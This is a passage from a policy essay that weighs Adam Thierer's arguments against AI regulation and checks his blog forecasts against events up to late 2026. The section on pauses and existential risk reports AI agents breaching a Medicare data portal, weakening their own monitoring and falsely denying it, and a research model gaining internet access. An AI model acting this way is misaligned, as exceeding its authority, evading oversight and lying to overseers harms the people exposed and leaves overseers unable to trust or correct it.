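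Others think even Thierer's opponents on the right accept too much AI-specific law. AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) calls him "indefatigable", but raises the concern that the moratorium fight distracted from the principle that neither Congress nor the states should regulate AI as such. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-journal article that cites Thierer's work, similarly finds that the urge to legislate more often "outruns its justification".

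Winter and Bullock's alternative is harder for Thierer to dismiss. They would avoid heavy regulation now but spend freely on government experts, secure testing and access to information, so that officials could act competently if a serious danger appeared. Building that capacity takes years, so a government that waits for proof of a gap may start too late. Because taxpayers would pay nearly all of the cost, Thierer's usual complaint about lost innovation carries little weight here.

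### What the internet shows

Thierer thinks the light regulation of the 1990s internet was a success and should be repeated, while many of his opponents cite social media as evidence that waiting to regulate does harm. David Newhoff, a writer on copyright, argues in The Hill's *A 10-year moratorium on AI regulation is madness* that Congress failed children by leaving social media companies alone and was about to repeat the error with AI. Wheeler's version of the argument is economic. In a paper quoted by Mireles (2026) in *Regulating AI*, Wheeler says that technological transitions produce bottlenecks, which then become "the birthplace of durable private power".

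Thierer answers criticism of social media by saying that people forget its benefits and ask for the impossible. In a September 2022 post on the Technology Liberation Front, he wrote that Democrats want platforms to remove more content and Republicans want them to remove less, and that bureaucrats would settle these disputes no better than companies do. He is persuasive about speech, where people disagree about what counts as harm. But his argument doesn't address market power, and it hardly applies to sexual images of children, which nobody defends.

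Thierer's argument for AI relies on courts to deal with harm after release. But for much of the internet, Congress closed off that remedy with Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Both sides overlook this when they cite the internet as a precedent. It makes social media a poor test of "release first, sue later", and it means the internet's success can't show that the approach works.

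Frazier and Thierer also cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to show that Congress can override the states without creating a new regulatory regime. But that law required local telephone companies to open their networks to competitors under federal supervision. They also cite drugs and medical devices, for which the Food and Drug Administration enforces federal standards that replace state ones. Critics who complain of "preemption without protection" would accept the same arrangement for AI.

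### Objections from the right

Some conservatives and libertarians share Thierer's dislike of regulation but object to the federal government blocking state AI laws. Jason Pye, who runs a small libertarian policy group, argued in *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI*, published by RealClearMarkets, that preemption would be easier to understand if Congress were working on a framework. He also accused Ted Cruz of inconsistency. In 2016 Cruz called it blackmail when the Obama administration used federal grants to push school standards on the states, and in 2025 he tied broadband money to the AI moratorium.

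Other conservatives care most about children and families. "A Future for the Family", a manifesto published in the journal First Things in January 2025, asked the political right to judge technologies by their effect on family life. Newhoff listed eight mostly Republican states, including Texas and Tennessee, that had passed or proposed laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Senator Blackburn said the moratorium could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Thierer was unhappy about this alliance. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, he wrote that things "may have gotten away from" even Trump.

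Frazier and Thierer reply that states would have kept any law that applied equally to AI and everything else. They suggest that a state worried about biased lending could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision systems. But the House moratorium defined such systems broadly enough to include ordinary statistical models, so it isn't clear that it would have allowed the law they suggest.

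Their argument about the patchwork of state laws is stronger. A large company can more easily afford to follow several sets of reporting and audit rules than a startup can. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2025) reply in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local rules, and that AI companies already comply with stricter European ones. This answers the concern for a company like Google, but not for one with ten employees. States could address this by exempting small developers. Mowshowitz is scathing about the claim that rules based on model size favour big companies, since those rules apply only to big companies.

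### Industry money

Sanders and Schneier say that AI companies and their investors have pushed the patchwork argument for years, with increasingly lavish spending on lobbying. That raises the question of who pays the people who make the argument. As a 501(c)(3) charity, the R Street Institute doesn't have to name its donors publicly. Thierer told The Wall Street Journal in 2019 that he used to consult for Facebook and other technology companies, and he later served on the US Chamber of Commerce's AI commission.

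These connections are a good reason to check Thierer's figures and notice which costs he leaves out, but they don't make his arguments wrong. He also hasn't always sided with the largest companies. In 2023 he attacked both the licensing agency that OpenAI's Sam Altman called for and the regulatory framework that Microsoft proposed. But he agrees with the industry on preemption, so his position there adds little independent support to the companies' case.

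### The Sanders–Casar bill

Thierer's position has changed little since 2023, but some of his opponents now want much stricter regulation. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Writing for the R Street Institute, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman called this "authoritarian thinking" and warned of "a new age of AI radicalism".

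They also accused Sanders of contradicting himself. That summer he had proposed that the government take a half stake in the leading AI companies and use their profits for public programmes, but a pause would shrink those profits. The contradiction is weaker than they suggest, because someone can want the public to own a share of the AI that companies build and also want those companies not to build superintelligence.

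Their economic point is stronger. They cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. Spending doesn't measure benefit, but if AI has become more valuable, more is lost by delaying it. In the earlier example, if the loss from a year's delay rose from 100 to 400, testing would not be worth the delay even at a 1% risk of disaster. However, more capable systems could also make the disaster more likely or larger, and the investment figure doesn't measure that risk.

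The bill is easier to criticize than Hadfield's register or Winter and Bullock's spending on expertise, neither of which needs prison sentences or an indefinite pause. In August R Street had asked the harder question of who should decide when a new model is safe enough to release. Under permissionless innovation the developer decides. The prospect of lawsuits gives it good reason to avoid harms it could afford to pay for, but much less reason to avoid a catastrophe costing many times what the company is worth, because no court can collect more than the company has.

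## The blog's predictions compared with what happened

Between August 2022 and January 2024, Thierer made seven forecasts about AI on the Technology Liberation Front that are definite enough to compare with events. Several summarise longer work he did for R Street. At a minimum, a forecast should have a date and be possible to prove wrong, and these seven meet that test to varying degrees. The one about Congress had a deadline, the one about state laws had none, and the one about jobs is only implied.

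A forecast can also come true for reasons its author didn't give. If Thierer says that regulation will hold Europe back in AI, and Europe does fall behind, regulation is only one of several possible causes. The verdicts below therefore cover only whether the outcomes he predicted happened, and his explanations need separate evidence.

### Congress and AI legislation

In a Technology Liberation Front post of 17 October 2023, Thierer predicted that Congress "will not pass any AI-related legislation this session". He thought the subject was too broad, too many interest groups wanted a say, and extreme proposals were crowding out practical ones.

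Congress proved him wrong within ten weeks. The annual defence act became law on 22 December 2023 with a subtitle on AI, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023). It required the Pentagon to reward people who find flaws in the AI models it uses, and to run a prize competition for detecting and watermarking AI-generated content. The next defence act, passed in December 2024, went further. ETO, the Georgetown University project that runs the AGORA archive, listed more than 20 AI provisions in it, including one for a new AI Security Center at the National Security Agency.

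Thierer was probably thinking of laws that regulate private companies, and on that reading he was right. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) notes that the 2024 provisions "do not substantially regulate the use of AI" and that the comprehensive bill some senators wanted never passed.

The essay that the blog post advertised was more careful. In R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023), Thierer said only that "broad-based" regulation would be hard to pass in the near term, and that narrow measures had a better chance of passing. One narrow bill he listed would have stopped AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. The 2024 defence act included a declaration that AI should not undermine human decisions about using nuclear weapons.

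Thierer's explanation for Congress's inaction is harder to check. Lawyers at the firm Mintz put more weight on disagreement between the parties over how urgently to regulate. Thierer also habitually expects inaction, and titled a January 2024 essay "My 2024 Tech Policy Prediction is Same as Always: No Legislative Action". Predicting every year that Congress won't act will usually be right, whatever the cause, although in April 2024 Congress did pass a law to force the sale of TikTok.

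### State laws and the thousand cuts

On 22 January 2024 Thierer warned that state and local rules would bring "a sort of 'death-by-a-thousand-cuts' for AI innovation". He was right that there would be many attempts to write such rules. R Street had counted 191 state AI bills in roughly the first nine months of 2023. By September 2025 more than 1,000 were pending nationwide, including over 130 in New York, according to Thierer's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025). Trump's executive order that December didn't stop the states, which were "increasingly" regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The interest came from both parties, according to Jones's *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (2026), written for a technology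 trade association.

Most AI bills fail to become law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that states had enacted or adopted by the summer of 2025, roughly one for every ten bills pending that year.

Even an enacted law may never take effect, as happened with Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The act, which Thierer cited to Congress as a danger, would have required companies to assess the risks of AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans or housing, and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature delayed the act, then replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to start. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the new law drops both requirements. Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and explain decisions that go against them.

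Colorado's replacement AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). California's rules on automated decisions start the same day, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) called "the real start of the compliance era" in *A view from DC*.

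Thierer could fairly cite Colorado's retreat as support for his view, since the state's own politicians decided that the first law was too burdensome. The retreat gives less support to his case for federal preemption, because Colorado fixed the problem without an act of Congress.

The laws on the most powerful models are also less varied than the word "patchwork" suggests. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all being built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting:

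- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for a report.
- **Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

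A company can meet both reporting deadlines by meeting New York's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the revenue threshold for New York's requirements at $500 million a year and the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. That fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and startups are exempt. Those laws alone are unlikely to prevent much innovation, though employers and chatbot companies face different rules.

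Meanwhile the industry has boomed. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman wrote that data-centre construction was set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released stronger models throughout 2026. Investment might have been higher still without the state laws, but a boom on this scale does not fit the prediction of death by a thousand cuts.

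The effect on smaller companies is harder to see, partly because governments don't always measure it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its new rules would cost businesses. The forecast can't be settled yet because several of the main laws haven't taken effect, but the evidence so far is against it.

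### Algorithmic fairness

In November 2022 Thierer predicted in the title of a post that technology regulation would "increasingly be driven through the prism of 'algorithmic fairness'". He and Neil Chilson, a fellow free-market analyst, had just published a paper on the subject with the Federalist Society.

This was a good forecast for about two years. Colorado's 2024 act focused on preventing algorithmic discrimination, and in early 2025 Thierer was opposing other broad AI bills in Virginia, Nebraska and Connecticut. Legislators then turned to other issues. Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination, and the three frontier laws deal with safety. Thierer told Congress in September 2025 that child-safety proposals in the states were "multiplying rapidly". In 2026 state legislators introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026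 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

Fairness remained a subject of AI legislation. In 2026, California's legislature passed a "No Robo Bosses Act" that would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson noted in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that no other state had such a ban. But the act was one of many AI bills, on subjects ranging from advertising to health care.

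Thierer's forecast partly held in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but he could reply that he meant something wider than discrimination. His 2022 post put the Kids Online Safety Act under the same heading, along with conservative bills against political bias on social media. On that reading, the child-safety laws and the White House's ban on buying ideologically biased models support his forecast. But a category that includes discrimination, hate speech, children's safety and political bias would cover most technology laws, so the forecast could hardly have failed.

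His forecast in February 2023 was more accurate. He wrote that rules for particular uses of AI had a better chance in the short term than broad ones. Morrison Foerster found in 2026 that most state AI laws target particular sectors or uses.

### Europe

The outcome has largely matched the title of Thierer's August 2022 post, "Why the Future of AI Will Not Be Invented in Europe". The strongest public models in late 2026 come from three American companies, and the best model with downloadable weights is Chinese, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Some of the research does happen in Europe, since Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. But Thierer had made a partial exception for Britain because it was planning lighter rules than the European Union.

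The EU's AI Act cannot have caused most of this gap. It was only a proposal when Thierer wrote, and his charts already showed Europe far behind in AI investment in 2021. The act entered into force in August 2024 and has applied in stages since. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, then due in August 2026, to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Companies might have held back because they expected the act. Thierer cited a survey in which 76% of British AI startups said that copying an EU proposal on developers' liability would hurt their business or make it unworkable. But the survey recorded only what companies expected, and those companies were in Britain, not the EU.

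He put much of the blame on earlier European rules, especially those on personal data, which he traced from the mid-1990s to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2018. That is more plausible, but his own figures weaken this explanation too. His chart of the world's largest internet companies has no European company in 2015, three years before the GDPR took effect. He also reported that Estonia attracted more venture capital per person than the United States, with Sweden not far behind. Both countries are subject to EU data rules, so if those rules were the main cause, it is hard to explain why Estonia and Sweden attracted so much investment. His forecast held, but his explanation is at best incomplete, because the size of the home market, access to capital and the head start of American technology companies could all matter as much.

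### Jobs

Thierer's blog post of 11 March 2023 on past automation scares implied that fears of mass unemployment would prove wrong again, and so far they have. In June 2026, Nicholas Thielman and Justin Callais wrote in the R Street Institute's *New Technology, Same Anxieties* that AI's overall effect on the labour market "remain[s] modest", though they cited a study that found declining opportunities for entry-level workers in jobs where AI can do the tasks itself. In November, Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large", which also suggests a modest overall effect, because mass replacement of workers would normally show up as a large gain.

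Thierer was more confident than his R Street colleagues. In *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn’t*, an R Street Institute op-ed of 30 July 2026, he quoted alarming headlines about robots and jobs from 2015 and 2016. He also cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would take over within five years. American radiologists are still in demand, and Thierer put their average pay at over $500,000.

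One of his two explanations is the Jevons paradox: when something becomes cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that total use goes up. If AI makes legal advice cheaper, for example, more people may hire lawyers. But if AI can do the extra work too, demand for advice can grow without protecting lawyers' jobs.

The other is Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers easily do many tasks that people find hard, such as complex calculation, but struggle with physical tasks that people do without thinking. This is reassuring for plumbers but much less so for people who do difficult intellectual work at a desk, because by the same logic their tasks should be among the easier ones to automate.

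Thierer's argument from past false alarms also depends on the new technology resembling the old. The systems that failed to replace radiologists by 2021 were far weaker than those of 2026, and workplaces are still adopting the new ones. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), only 16% of American employees said they used AI daily. The forecast has held so far, but there has been little time to test it. Thierer titled a 2024 essay "We Can't Predict the Future of Work", and that caution applies to reassuring predictions as well as frightening ones.

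### The war on computing and open models

In September 2023 Thierer wrote that AI policy "threatens to devolve into an all-out war on computation" and that open-source AI was especially at risk. That month Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a new AI agency and licences for the most powerful systems.

For almost three years, little of this happened. Congress did not enact the senators' plan, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict California bill on large models in September 2024. The frontier laws that three states later passed require developers to publish information and report incidents, but not to get a licence. The White House promoted open models in its AI Action Plan. Anyone can still download very capable open models, and Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best one was about three months behind the leading closed models.

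On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off worldwide access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most powerful models, because of concerns about hacking. *Model Panic* (2026), by Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, describes the episode and criticises the thinking behind it. The order was close to what Thierer had feared, since a government stopped people from using a commercial model because of what it could do. But it came from the administration whose AI plan he had praised, and it applied to closed models, not open ones. Dalton points out that the Chinese company Zhipu released a competitive open model the next day.

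Anthropic had a successor, Fable 5.2, on the market by November, so the cut-off did not become a lasting ban on models of that strength. The forecast was partly right. Washington did restrict powerful AI, but the predicted attack on open-source AI has so far consisted mostly of proposals.

### Pauses and existential risk

Thierer argued in June 2023 that pauses in AI development were "largely futile because many nations will not agree to them". Three months later he described the existential risk from very powerful AI as hypothetical. In 2026 AI companies began to slow down voluntarily, and some of their systems caused real problems, so both claims can now be tested against more evidence.

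Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would give its new model, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before others had similar hacking tools. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear improvement in finding them. In effect, Anthropic applied the precautionary principle to its own product. Dalton replied in *Model Panic* that similar capabilities had spread beyond the selected group within weeks. If so, the restriction gave defenders only a short head start, though that still has some value.

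OpenAI had more direct evidence. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In two other cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's monitoring of them, and one then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

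The risk that AI agents will exceed their authority and do some harm is therefore no longer hypothetical. Whether more capable agents could do so on a catastrophic scale is still disputed, and 19 mostly small incidents can't settle it. They are the early failures that people who worry about catastrophe would expect, but people noticed them and the damage was limited, as Thierer's trial-and-error approach assumes.

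OpenAI also paused work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Even an 11-day pause can therefore give a company time to improve its safeguards.

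These pauses partly support Thierer's faith in self-regulation, since OpenAI stopped without a law requiring it to. But OpenAI decided for itself when the danger was over, and its rivals were free to continue.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI tried to address the problem of rivals on 30 November by proposing that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Under the proposal, laboratories would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily game that measure.

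Even if the American laboratories agree to pause, Chinese developers might not join them. If Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap is right, Chinese companies could catch up in roughly that time. Thierer's doubts about international agreement are therefore still reasonable, and there is no pause that binds all countries. But governments have not seriously tried to negotiate one, so events have not shown that trying would be futile.

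The table gives the position on each forecast in early December 2026.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Congress will pass no AI legislation this session | Two defence acts with AI provisions, but no broad regulation of companies | Failed as worded |
| January 2024 | State rules will bring "death-by-a-thousand-cuts" | Many bills and fewer laws, during an investment boom; several main laws start in 2027 | Undecided |
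| November 2022 | "Algorithmic fairness" will increasingly drive technology regulation | True until about 2025, when frontier safety and chatbots took over | Partly held |
| August 2022 | Europe will not invent the future of AI | American and Chinese companies lead, though EU rules explain little of the gap | Held |
| March 2023 | Fears of mass unemployment will prove wrong again (implied) | Modest effects overall, with some signs of harm to entry-level workers | Held so far |
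| September 2023 | AI policy is heading for a war on computing and open-source AI | A temporary federal cut-off of two closed models; open models still available | Partly held |
| April–September 2023 | Pauses are futile and existential risk is hypothetical | Short company pauses and minor harm from agents; no global pause and no catastrophe | Undecided |
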